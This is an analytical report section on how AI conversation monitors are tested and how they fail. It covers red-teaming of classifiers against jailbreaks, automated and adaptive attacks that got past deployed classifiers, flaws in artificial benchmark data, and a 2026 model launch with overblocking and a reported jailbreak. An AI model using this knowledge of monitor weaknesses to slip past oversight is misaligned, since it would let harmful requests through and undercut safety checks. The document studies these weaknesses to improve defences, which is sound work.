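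Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have undergone the most extensive published red-teaming (testing by people trying to defeat the system) of any conversation monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses mainly on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Occasional lucky answers would be of limited use, because making a weapon takes many steps and someone without expertise cannot check the answers.

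The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answered at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A programming error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly raised an alarm, which made one report look successful at first.

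The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests.

In a later public challenge, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier result, no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, applied only to the attackers and the very cautious prototype in that test.

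### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further tests revealed attacks that either scattered a request through harmless material or disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded in January 2026 with a new design, Constitutional Classifiers++, which they built in three steps.

They began with the exchange classifier described earlier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. A coded answer can be identical to an innocent one, so retuning a classifier that reads only answers would not have caught it without also flagging innocent answers.

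Next came the cascade. Most of the remaining cost, about 77%, lay in its first stage, so the final version replaced that stage with the probe. The model has to compute its internal activations anyway, and the probe only calculates a weighted sum of them, which costs almost nothing. For exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, the system combines two opinions:

`final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score`

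Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal state. In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, but nobody had designed those attacks to evade a probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did. The structural limit still applies to the probe, because identical conversations produce identical activations.

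For each version, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability, here called a serious failure, if it produced answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic flagged | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
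|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

With so few failures, the exchange classifier's lower rate could easily be luck. If the two systems were equally strong and all attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in four. The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, a result that would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

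The systems also differed in which models they guarded, and for the last two versions the company raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced half of the questions and gave the red-teamers practice questions with marking schemes. Most of these changes should have made the attackers more effective, so they probably don't explain the improvement.

Four of the old system's 13 failures were universal, meaning that the system answered all eight questions at half detail. Attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal failure, which took 100 hours to find. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal failures. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours.

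Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. This is arguably the most informative result in the paper, because the system was the same and the main differences were who attacked it and how.

The table shows that the new architecture reduced false alarms by about a third, a smaller improvement than the summaries suggest. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with a rebuilt version of the old design, which flagged 0.073% of real traffic, while the final system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it starts from the 2025 classifiers, which refused 0.38%. The final system flagged slightly more than the two versions before it. Its clearest gain was in compute, which fell to about a fortieth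 of the exchange classifier's.

### Automated attacks

Human red-teamers get tired and run out of ideas, while an automated attack can continue for as long as somebody pays for it. Zhu and colleagues report that one such attack got between 92% and 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, depending on the model, and that the strongest model lost only about 2% of its accuracy. The exact percentages mean little with so few requests, but the attack clearly defeated a monitor that had held up against human attackers.

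Automated attacks tend to send long series of similar queries, so a stateful defence, which tracks queries over time, might catch them. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups similar queries and judges each group in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. The monitor cut one automated attack's success rate from 77% to zero, but attackers who adapted to the grouping succeeded up to 100% of the time.

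The researchers tested their own versions of the defence, which used general-purpose models with prompts, so a monitor trained for the job might do better. Grouping queries also led to more false alarms. Without any attack, the defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the same classifier blocked when it judged each query alone. The pattern of results against attacks resembles the history of mimicry, in which a detector did well against existing attacks and badly against attacks designed for it. This time, the same researchers built the defence and designed the attacks, so the two results appeared together instead of five years apart.

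### What red-teaming can establish

If a red-teamer succeeds even once, that proves a weakness exists. Red-teaming also tests the whole system, including the software around the classifier, so it can expose mistakes like the one that let the model keep writing after an alarm. A test on stored conversations would have missed that mistake, because it would have counted the alarm as a correct detection.

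A failure to break the system is harder to interpret, because the attempts were not independent. The red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system in 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds on average, so many must have been small variations on others. If the attempts had been independent, finding no universal jailbreak would have put the chance of finding one below about 1.5 in 100,000 per attempt, with 95% confidence.

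The rate per attempt also understates the danger of a universal jailbreak, because an attacker needs to find it only once and can then use it on nearly every question and pass it on. The time and money needed to find the first one would be a better measure of a monitor's strength, and the bounty programmes give a rough idea of both. They show what several hundred people could do for rewards of up to $35,000, but are much weaker evidence of what a well-funded group with experts and automated tools could do.

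The results also depend on what the organisers asked for. The graders marked detailed answers to particular questions about weapons. Someone who gathers harmless fragments through several accounts and assembles them afterwards might never get an answer that the graders would mark as harmful, so a good score in these programmes is weak evidence of how well a system handles split requests.

Cunningham and colleagues recommend repeating human red-teaming regularly, because a developer who relies only on automated tests may end up with a monitor that does well on those tests but poorly on most other attacks. Each round's result applies to one version of the monitor and the attacks known at the time.

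## Audits of the test data

The detection rates and false-positive rates in the last few sections depend on the traces used to test the detectors. Between 2000 and 2003, critics showed that the most ambitious intrusion-detection benchmark contained clues that real attacks would not have left. It mainly tested detectors that read network traffic, not system calls. But most of its faults can occur wherever test data are artificial, as they are in many tests of conversation monitors.

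### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 DARPA paid Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, to compare intrusion detectors on shared data. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, explains why the laboratory did not record a working network. Doing so would have exposed private information, and live attacks could have caused damage. Removing the private information from a recording would have meant checking every email, file transfer and web session, and attacks inserted afterwards might have been easy to spot.

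The laboratory therefore built a private network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, who sent mail, edited documents and browsed copies of real websites. Some of the emails were artificial text whose word and word-pair frequencies matched those of about 10,000 real messages. The staff then attacked a few machines on this network. Each type of attack took between a week and a month to develop.

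Participants tuned their detectors on training data, ran them on unlabelled test data and sent back a list of alarms.

| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Seven weeks, with labelled attacks | Three weeks, two of them free of attacks |
| Test data | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Attacks | More than 300, of 38 types, in training and test data together | 201, of 58 types, in the test data |
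| Participants | Six research groups | Eight organisations with 18 systems |
| Best results at ten false alarms a day | 63–93% of attacks of types seen in training | 40–55% of the attacks each system was meant to catch (top four systems) |

In 1998, even the best systems missed about half of the new attacks that broke in from outside or disrupted a service. Lippmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for ways to detect new attacks instead of extending lists of rules. This favoured anomaly detection, but artificial traffic can inflate the results of anomaly detectors the most, because they learn what is normal from the traffic itself.

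### McHugh's critique

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) reviewed the published record of the evaluations and found large gaps. The most serious gap concerned false alarms. These come entirely from harmless background traffic, so the artificial traffic needed to set off detectors about as often as real traffic does. As far as McHugh could tell, nobody had checked whether it did. The laboratory claimed that its traffic resembled that of Air Force bases but published few of the measurements behind the claim.

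Real internet traffic also contains a lot of junk, such as malformed packets (packets are the small units in which networks carry data) and sudden floods of packets from badly written software. Some of this junk looks just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any of it in the test data.

The simulated base also had suspiciously little traffic. On four days that McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. This mattered because the laboratory reported false alarms per day. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector with ten a day at 50 kilobits per second would have 100 a day in that building. McHugh pointed out that changing the timestamps could produce any number of false alarms per day from the same data.

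McHugh traced this measure to research on spotting particular words in recorded speech, where a military customer had worried about how many alarms an operator could handle. Axelsson shared this sensible worry, but the number of alarms a day predicts an operator's workload only if the test traffic is as heavy as the real traffic.

The attacks were unrealistic in other ways. The laboratory used similar numbers of attacks from each of four categories, although scans for weak points were by far the most common in practice. A system's overall detection rate was therefore a poor guide to its performance in the field. Most of the attacks also targeted the same three machines. A participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring every other machine, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

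Some of McHugh's objections concerned what counts as one case. The evaluation scored each network session separately, and its rules appeared to prevent a detector from labeling earlier sessions after a later one revealed an attack. A detector that connected several sessions could therefore get less credit than it deserved. Conversation benchmarks have the same difficulty when a request is split into parts, because the tester has to decide whether an alarm at the first part is a success.

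McHugh did not show that any of this had changed the results. On whether the artificial set-up mattered, he wrote "perhaps and perhaps not", and he left it to the laboratory to prove that it didn't. He also acknowledged that the evaluation was the only large-scale attempt of its kind.

### A detector that should have failed

Three years later, in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) tested the data by building a detector that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred, and afterwards it raised an alarm at any new one.

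The best version read the third byte of the sender's four-byte internet address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, which would have put it among the top systems of 1999.

Flagging new addresses worked because the simulated internet was tiny. In the attack-free weeks, only 29 different outside addresses connected to the base, and half of them had appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic. Almost any new address therefore belonged to an attacker. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses, and 53% of them appeared only in the second half of the recording. A public web server gets new visitors all the time, so a new address isn't suspicious.

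Another clue was a counter that each packet carries and every router on the way reduces by one. In many attacks the counter was one lower than in normal traffic, probably because the laboratory generated the attacks and the background traffic on different machines.

Mahoney and Chan did not want to throw away data that had cost so much to make, so they mixed in an equal number of hours of traffic from the university server. Let *r* be the number of different values that a feature, such as the sender's address, takes in a recording. For the mixture,

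`max(r_simulated, r_real) ≤ r_mixed ≤ r_simulated + r_real`

If the real traffic is far more varied than the artificial traffic, a mixture of the two is about as varied as the real traffic, and the artificial regularity disappears. The detector that had caught 79 attacks caught none on the mixed data.

They then retested five proper anomaly detectors, four of which they had developed. They counted a detection as plausible if the feature that raised the alarm had anything to do with how the attack worked. The table gives the number of plausible detections out of all detections.

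| Detector | Simulated traffic | Simulated and real traffic mixed |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE (one of its settings) | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| PHAD | 31 of 51 | 19 of 23 |
| ALAD | 16 of 47 | 10 of 12 |
| LERAD | 49 of 87 | 25 of 30 |
| NETAD | 61 of 128 | 27 of 41 |

Total detections by their own four detectors fell from 313 to 106. The plausible share rose from about half to about three quarters, but the number of plausible detections also fell by about half, from 157 to 81. So the drop came partly from removing the false clues and partly because the more varied background made it harder to detect attacks for good reasons.

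Mahoney and Chan called their plausibility test somewhat subjective, and their real traffic came from one server and contained some attacks. They thought the evaluation's other data, the audit logs from inside the attacked machines, might be unaffected because real hardware and software had produced them. Those logs are the evaluation data most similar to system-call traces. The New Mexico experiments are even less likely to be affected, since Forrest and colleagues recorded programs in everyday use as well as in scripted tests.

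KDnuggets (2007) reported that, despite the criticism, researchers kept using the DARPA data and a popular machine-learning dataset based on them "for lack of anything better".

### Outside the closed world

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone used machine-learning anomaly detectors on working networks, even though researchers had published a great many. Better test data would help, but they argued that intrusion detection was also an unusually difficult use of machine learning.

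Machine learning works best at recognising things similar to what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That is safe only if the examples cover everything normal. This "closed world" assumption never holds on a real network.

In normal traffic, the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change drastically within seconds or hours. Averages over longer periods are steadier, but a brief attack may not show up in them. Mistakes also matter more in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage.

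Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for security, but they asked researchers to start from a narrow threat model, stating what kind of attack the detector should find, in what setting, and what the consequences of a mistake would be. They also wanted researchers to examine why a detector raised each alarm, including the correct ones. If an alarm shows only that something is unusual, the operator must work out whether it is harmful. Mahoney and Chan's results show why correct alarms need checking too, because a detection rate of 45% looked respectable until somebody examined what the detections were based on.

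Conversation monitors avoid part of this criticism. Most of them work from a description of harm, so they don't have to treat everything unfamiliar as an attack. Some have a narrow purpose, such as blocking help with biological weapons. A language model can also give a reason for its alarm. In Pramod and colleagues' experiments, the prompted monitors wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each score. This makes alarms easier to review, although the stated reason isn't always what produced the score. The objection about variety still applies in full, since people's conversations are at least as varied as network traffic.

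### Counting the errors

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked how common such problems were. They listed ten pitfalls, looked for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences, and found at least three in every paper.

Several of the pitfalls also appear in the DARPA data. "Sampling bias" means that the data don't represent the real problem. "Spurious correlations" are clues that separate attacks from harmless cases in the data but have nothing to do with the attacks, and 20% of the papers had them. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that learns which part of the internet the attacks come from, which is close to what the one-byte detector did. They also recommend comparing every complicated method with a simple one. If someone had done this in 1999, they might have found the flaw in the DARPA data sooner.

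Another pitfall is choosing thresholds or other settings on the test data, as both Hofmeyr and colleagues and Warrender and colleagues did in their system-call experiments.

A newer audit, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), examined all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. Many of the papers were about finding bugs or writing secure code, so the counts are not error rates for conversation monitors.

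Some of the nine pitfalls apply to monitors. One is leakage, where a model has seen the test data during training. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to a model's training data, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Another is relying on a language model's labels, which can look right but contain subtle mistakes.

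*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) points out that reviewers who rerun a paper's code often miss flaws such as sampling bias or an unrealistic share of attacks. Rerunning the one-byte detector on the simulated traffic, for example, would have produced the same 45% score every time.

### Who wrote the conversations?

Pramod and colleagues, whose benchmark measures when a monitor raises its alarm, are fairly open about its weaknesses, including its reliance on a single model, Gemma 4, to write the transcripts. But because Gemma wrote both the harmful and the harmless conversations, a monitor can't separate them by style alone. The researchers also tried eight other models as monitors, in case Gemma was unusually good at judging its own writing.

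Still, the data contains at least one false clue. In some of the split requests, Gemma saw the attacker's overall goal while writing the agent's part, and the agent sometimes began to pursue that goal before the user had asked for it. A real agent could not know the goal that early, so this probably makes some attacks easier to detect than they would be in real use. Leakage is also possible. The finished transcripts were new, but their starting points came from public datasets that the monitors' models may have seen in training.

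The risk for the Zscaler detector described in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* is closer to the one in the DARPA data. Most of its harmless test conversations were real chats and some of its jailbreaks were artificial, so some of its accuracy may come from telling real conversations from artificial ones. Testing a conversational version of the one-byte detector, perhaps one that used only the length of each message, would give an idea of how many clues to this difference the data contains.

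Brown and colleagues' test of split requests had a similar difference because a language model had rewritten the dangerous questions but not the harmless ones. The detectors still did poorly, so the difference in writing can't have helped them much.

Mahoney and Chan's remedy of adding real traffic doesn't transfer easily, because it relied on anomaly detectors learning what was normal from the mixture. A monitor that learns from labelled examples could instead learn to treat artificial conversations as attacks. If all the real conversations are harmless and all the artificial ones are attacks, adding more real conversations only reinforces that error. The harmless examples also need to include artificial conversations from the same author as the attacks, as in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark.

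### Labels and thresholds

In the DARPA data, the laboratory knew when each attack took place because it launched the attacks itself. It is harder to tell when a conversation becomes harmful. Two models separately marked the agent's first harmful step in 40 of Pramod and colleagues' split requests, and they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. With so few transcripts, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%.

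A disagreement of one message matters because the benchmark scores the timing of alarms, not only whether a conversation is harmful. One of its monitors often raised the alarm one message before the marked step, so moving the label one message earlier would turn many of those failures into successes. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that they are right, because both may have misunderstood the conversation. People did not label the harmful steps, partly to spare them from reading large amounts of harmful material.

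When the researchers set the thresholds beforehand on a separate set of conversations, the monitors' timing scores on split requests fell by about 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large drop, given that the best score was 0.50. The small size of the separate set may explain part of it. With 58 harmless conversations and a limit of 10% false positives, the threshold depends on the five or six that looked most suspicious, and a different 58 might have given quite a different threshold.

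Pramod and colleagues avoided one common mistake by not reporting F1, which, like precision, depends on the share of attacks in the test. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations has an F1 of 0.9 if half of the conversations are attacks, but about 0.0002 if one in 100,000 is.

They also warn against treating their detection scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real users. One reason for caution is that the harmless conversations were built from tasks that others had written as counterparts to the attacks, with a model filling in the rest. Real users paste in error messages, change the subject, make jokes that look bad out of context and leave halfway through. Such behavior is the equivalent of the malformed packets missing from the DARPA data, and nobody can tell from the benchmark how many false alarms it would cause.

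### Why artificial data are hard to replace

Defenders of artificial data can reply that researchers have little choice. McHugh made a similar point in slides for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, noting that real network data are hard to label and that artificial data bring other problems.

Conversations are harder to publish as test data than system calls. The New Mexico group could publish recordings of real programs because a list of system calls without file names or contents reveals little about anyone. A monitor can judge almost nothing about a conversation without its contents, which may include someone's medical history or their employer's secrets.

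Real misuse is also hard to collect. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark contains 582 harmful split requests. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, finding that many real cases would mean searching about 58 million conversations. No one can read them all, so a company would have to use a monitor to pick out the likely cases. The collection would then consist mostly of misuse that the monitor already catches, and a test on it would make the monitor look better than it is.

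But this argument applies much more to attacks than to harmless conversations. A company can measure how often its monitor flags real traffic without publishing any conversations, and if misuse is rare, nearly all of the flags are false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their exchange classifier flagged 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic, compared with 0.1% of the exchanges in the public WildChat collection. If the threshold was the same both times, the flag rate on the public data was two to three times too high. For a benchmark with artificial harmless conversations, the error could be much larger and in either direction.

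Attacks also change, which a fixed benchmark can't capture. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) introduces a collection of dated harmless prompts and jailbreaks covering ten months, so researchers can train a detector on earlier months and test it on later ones. A random split would train the detector on some attacks invented after some of the test cases, a mistake that Arp and colleagues call "temporal snooping". One detector that started with a month of human labels and then retrained on its own predictions did as well as a detector trained on correct labels for the whole period. That is encouraging for companies that can't label everything by hand, but such a detector could also learn to ignore a new kind of attack that it missed the first time.

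## Observation of systems in use

Researchers have also studied intrusion detection in daily use, mostly through the people who handle its alarms. Less such evidence exists for conversation monitors, and most of it comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5 between June and September 2026 is one of the fuller records.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks for intrusions. Several kinds of detectors send alerts to the team, whose analysts decide which ones need a response.

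For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, then interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of which were in Britain. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, another in 50 of every 200. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who added that the team still had to look at every alert.

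The interviews showed that "false positive" could mean two things. Sometimes the detector is wrong. But often it correctly finds what its rule describes, and the activity has a legitimate explanation. Analysts call this a benign trigger. A typical example is an alert about an outdated version of Java at a company that knows its software is old and has decided to keep using it. Another came from a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale triggered the alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

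A more accurate detector would not have prevented the Java alert, since the rule was already right. Interpreting such alerts requires someone who knows the organisation. One analyst recalled a flood of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the security team about the tool, and the networking team, who sat beside them, did not know what was happening.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses counts of alerts rather than interviews, which record what people believe about their alarms. The network monitor at the US supercomputing centre they studied raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

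| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The figure for benign triggers is a minimum because the researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause. Outside security firms testing the centre's defences triggered about 2.7 million of these alerts.

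The 0.01% is easy to misread because its 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks. A single break-in accounted for 1,101 of them; the intruder then used the hijacked server to try more than a thousand logins elsewhere. There was one successful attack for every 4.8 million alerts.

The centre automatically blocked the source of about 45% of the alerts. This left roughly 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. Although the centre blocked automatically only on patterns in which it had high confidence, about 39% of the alerts it handled this way were benign triggers.

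Yang and colleagues also had investigators' reports on 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022. Four had set off no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from users or in other ways. With so few attacks, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%, and the count excludes attacks that nobody discovered. The researchers could measure misses only because the investigators' reports did not depend on the alerts.

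### How people judge alarms

Human reviewers usually check the alarms from a detector with low precision, but they make mistakes too. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from the centre's own records. Two were real threats and four were false alarms, and the analysts had about five minutes for each case.

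The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, or 83%, compared with the 67% they would have scored by calling everything a false alarm. On the two real threats, they gave the right verdict 19 times out of 24.

Only 22 of the 72 answers gave both a correct verdict and a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts recognised that some developers' activity was harmless, but only one could say why it had raised the alarm. Several participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database of equipment. Time pressure probably made the explanations worse. This matters for monitoring conversations because a company that bans a user may have to defend the decision on appeal, and a reviewer who reached the right verdict by instinct can do little to help explain it.

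The rarity of real attacks seems to affect analysts' judgement as well as the precision of alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes a 2012 study in which one group trained on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. Both groups then judged a set that was 32% real. The group trained on the 52% set caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Even the 12% set had a far higher share of real alarms than the supercomputing centre's analysts saw.

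AI systems have begun to take over some of the work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months at a university's security operations centre, where two doctoral students worked shifts as analysts and built an AI assistant. When given an alert, the assistant looks up the evidence in the centre's systems and drafts a report. It cannot change anything in those systems, and an analyst makes the decision.

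Experienced analysts could use the assistant during the last four months. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Banstola and colleagues attribute this mainly to the assistant presenting its evidence in the form analysts already used, which let them check it quickly. But the reuse rate doesn't measure how carefully they checked, since an analyst who had stopped checking would also reuse nearly everything.

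An alarm can also be correct, reach the right people and change nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' credit card data from Target, the US retailer. A newly installed tool detected the intruders' malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Many security teams do the same, because they have seen too many false alarms to let software interrupt the business.

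### Claude Fable 5: launch and suspension

Anthropic let Fable 5's classifiers act immediately, but the action they took was fairly mild. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence, and Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

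Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned the classifiers to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and it was temporarily sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. The 5% is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged, because Fable's classifiers covered many more subjects and Anthropic counted whole sessions.

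An average also does not show which users are most affected. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling found that Fable switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". The engineer Addy Osmani listed harmless requests that had also triggered the switch, including one for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data.

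An anonymous tester, seconds0, ran a more systematic test, sending 120 multiple-choice questions from a public academic test to Fable. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. They blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, 11 of 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology. The four-question gap between school biology and virology, which the tester emphasized, could easily be chance. The 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, so it is a poor guide to how often the average user would be blocked. The blocks on biology questions fit Anthropic's statement that most biology would go to Opus, so many of them are closer to benign triggers than to malfunctions.

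One safeguard, which covered requests for help with developing advanced language models, gave users no notice. Anthropic's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can have a narrower target and cause fewer false positives. The company called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make it visible. The original reasoning had some merit, because an attacker who sees each alarm can learn from it. But users cannot report a false alarm they never see, so hiding the alarms also removes a source of evidence about mistakes.

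On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

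Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

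The dispute was partly about how to judge a single failure. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with its partners. Anthropic says the score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The scale can distinguish failures that an ordinary detection rate would count equally. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find Log4Shell, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

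### Redeployment and the August change

Fable returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. However, the change also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

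Since the launch, the classifiers have also blocked a wide "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic classed the reported jailbreaks as this kind. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and says it still blocks a large fraction of the "low-risk dual use" group, which includes looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

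it-daily's *False Positives* describes a case where Fable would not look for unused lines in source code without first switching to Opus. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a file could be enough to trigger a block. *Unsafe* is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so this is much the same mistake as the alarm about the drop table. A language model ought to handle such words better than a fixed pattern does, but a classifier with a wide enough safety margin will still block the request.

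On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Staff had rewritten its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork would now mostly reach Fable.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less. For them, Anthropic is relying on access programmes that check who the user is. Analysts do something similar with benign triggers when they can't tell harmless activity from malicious activity and have to find out who is behind it. This approach also moves part of the problem from the classifier to the identity check, which an impostor or someone with a stolen login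 might pass.

### What the published figures leave out

| Question | Figure in Anthropic's announcements |
|---|---|
| How often did Fable switch to a weaker model at launch? | In fewer than 5% of sessions |
| How often does the new classifier block the technique in the Amazon report? | In over 99% of cases |
| How much did biology-related switches fall in August? | By about 85% |
| How many more coding requests did the July classifier flag? | None |
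| What share of flagged requests was harmless? | None |
| How much real misuse did the classifiers miss, before or after each change? | None |

The August change is hard to assess without a figure for misuse. Suppose 100,000 biology requests a week set off a switch before the change, including ten real attempts at misuse, and 15,000 do so afterwards. The reduction is 85% whether the 15,000 include all ten attempts or none of them. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean a wide range of detection rates.

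The early figure of under 5% comes from real traffic, which no outside researcher could have measured. The 85% figure is slightly weaker evidence because it comes from testing, and Anthropic's announcement does not break it down by type of user. Both figures measure how often the classifiers interfere, not how much harm they prevent.

User complaints are evidence only about false alarms, because someone who gets harmful help past a classifier has no reason to report it. Outside testing has a similar bias, since anyone can send Fable 120 school questions, while a test for missed misuse requires dangerous questions and someone qualified to grade the answers. Public pressure on a company will therefore come mostly from people the monitor has wrongly stopped. That pressure may well lead to better classifiers, as it seems to have done in August, but a company could also relieve it by simply making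 them less sensitive.

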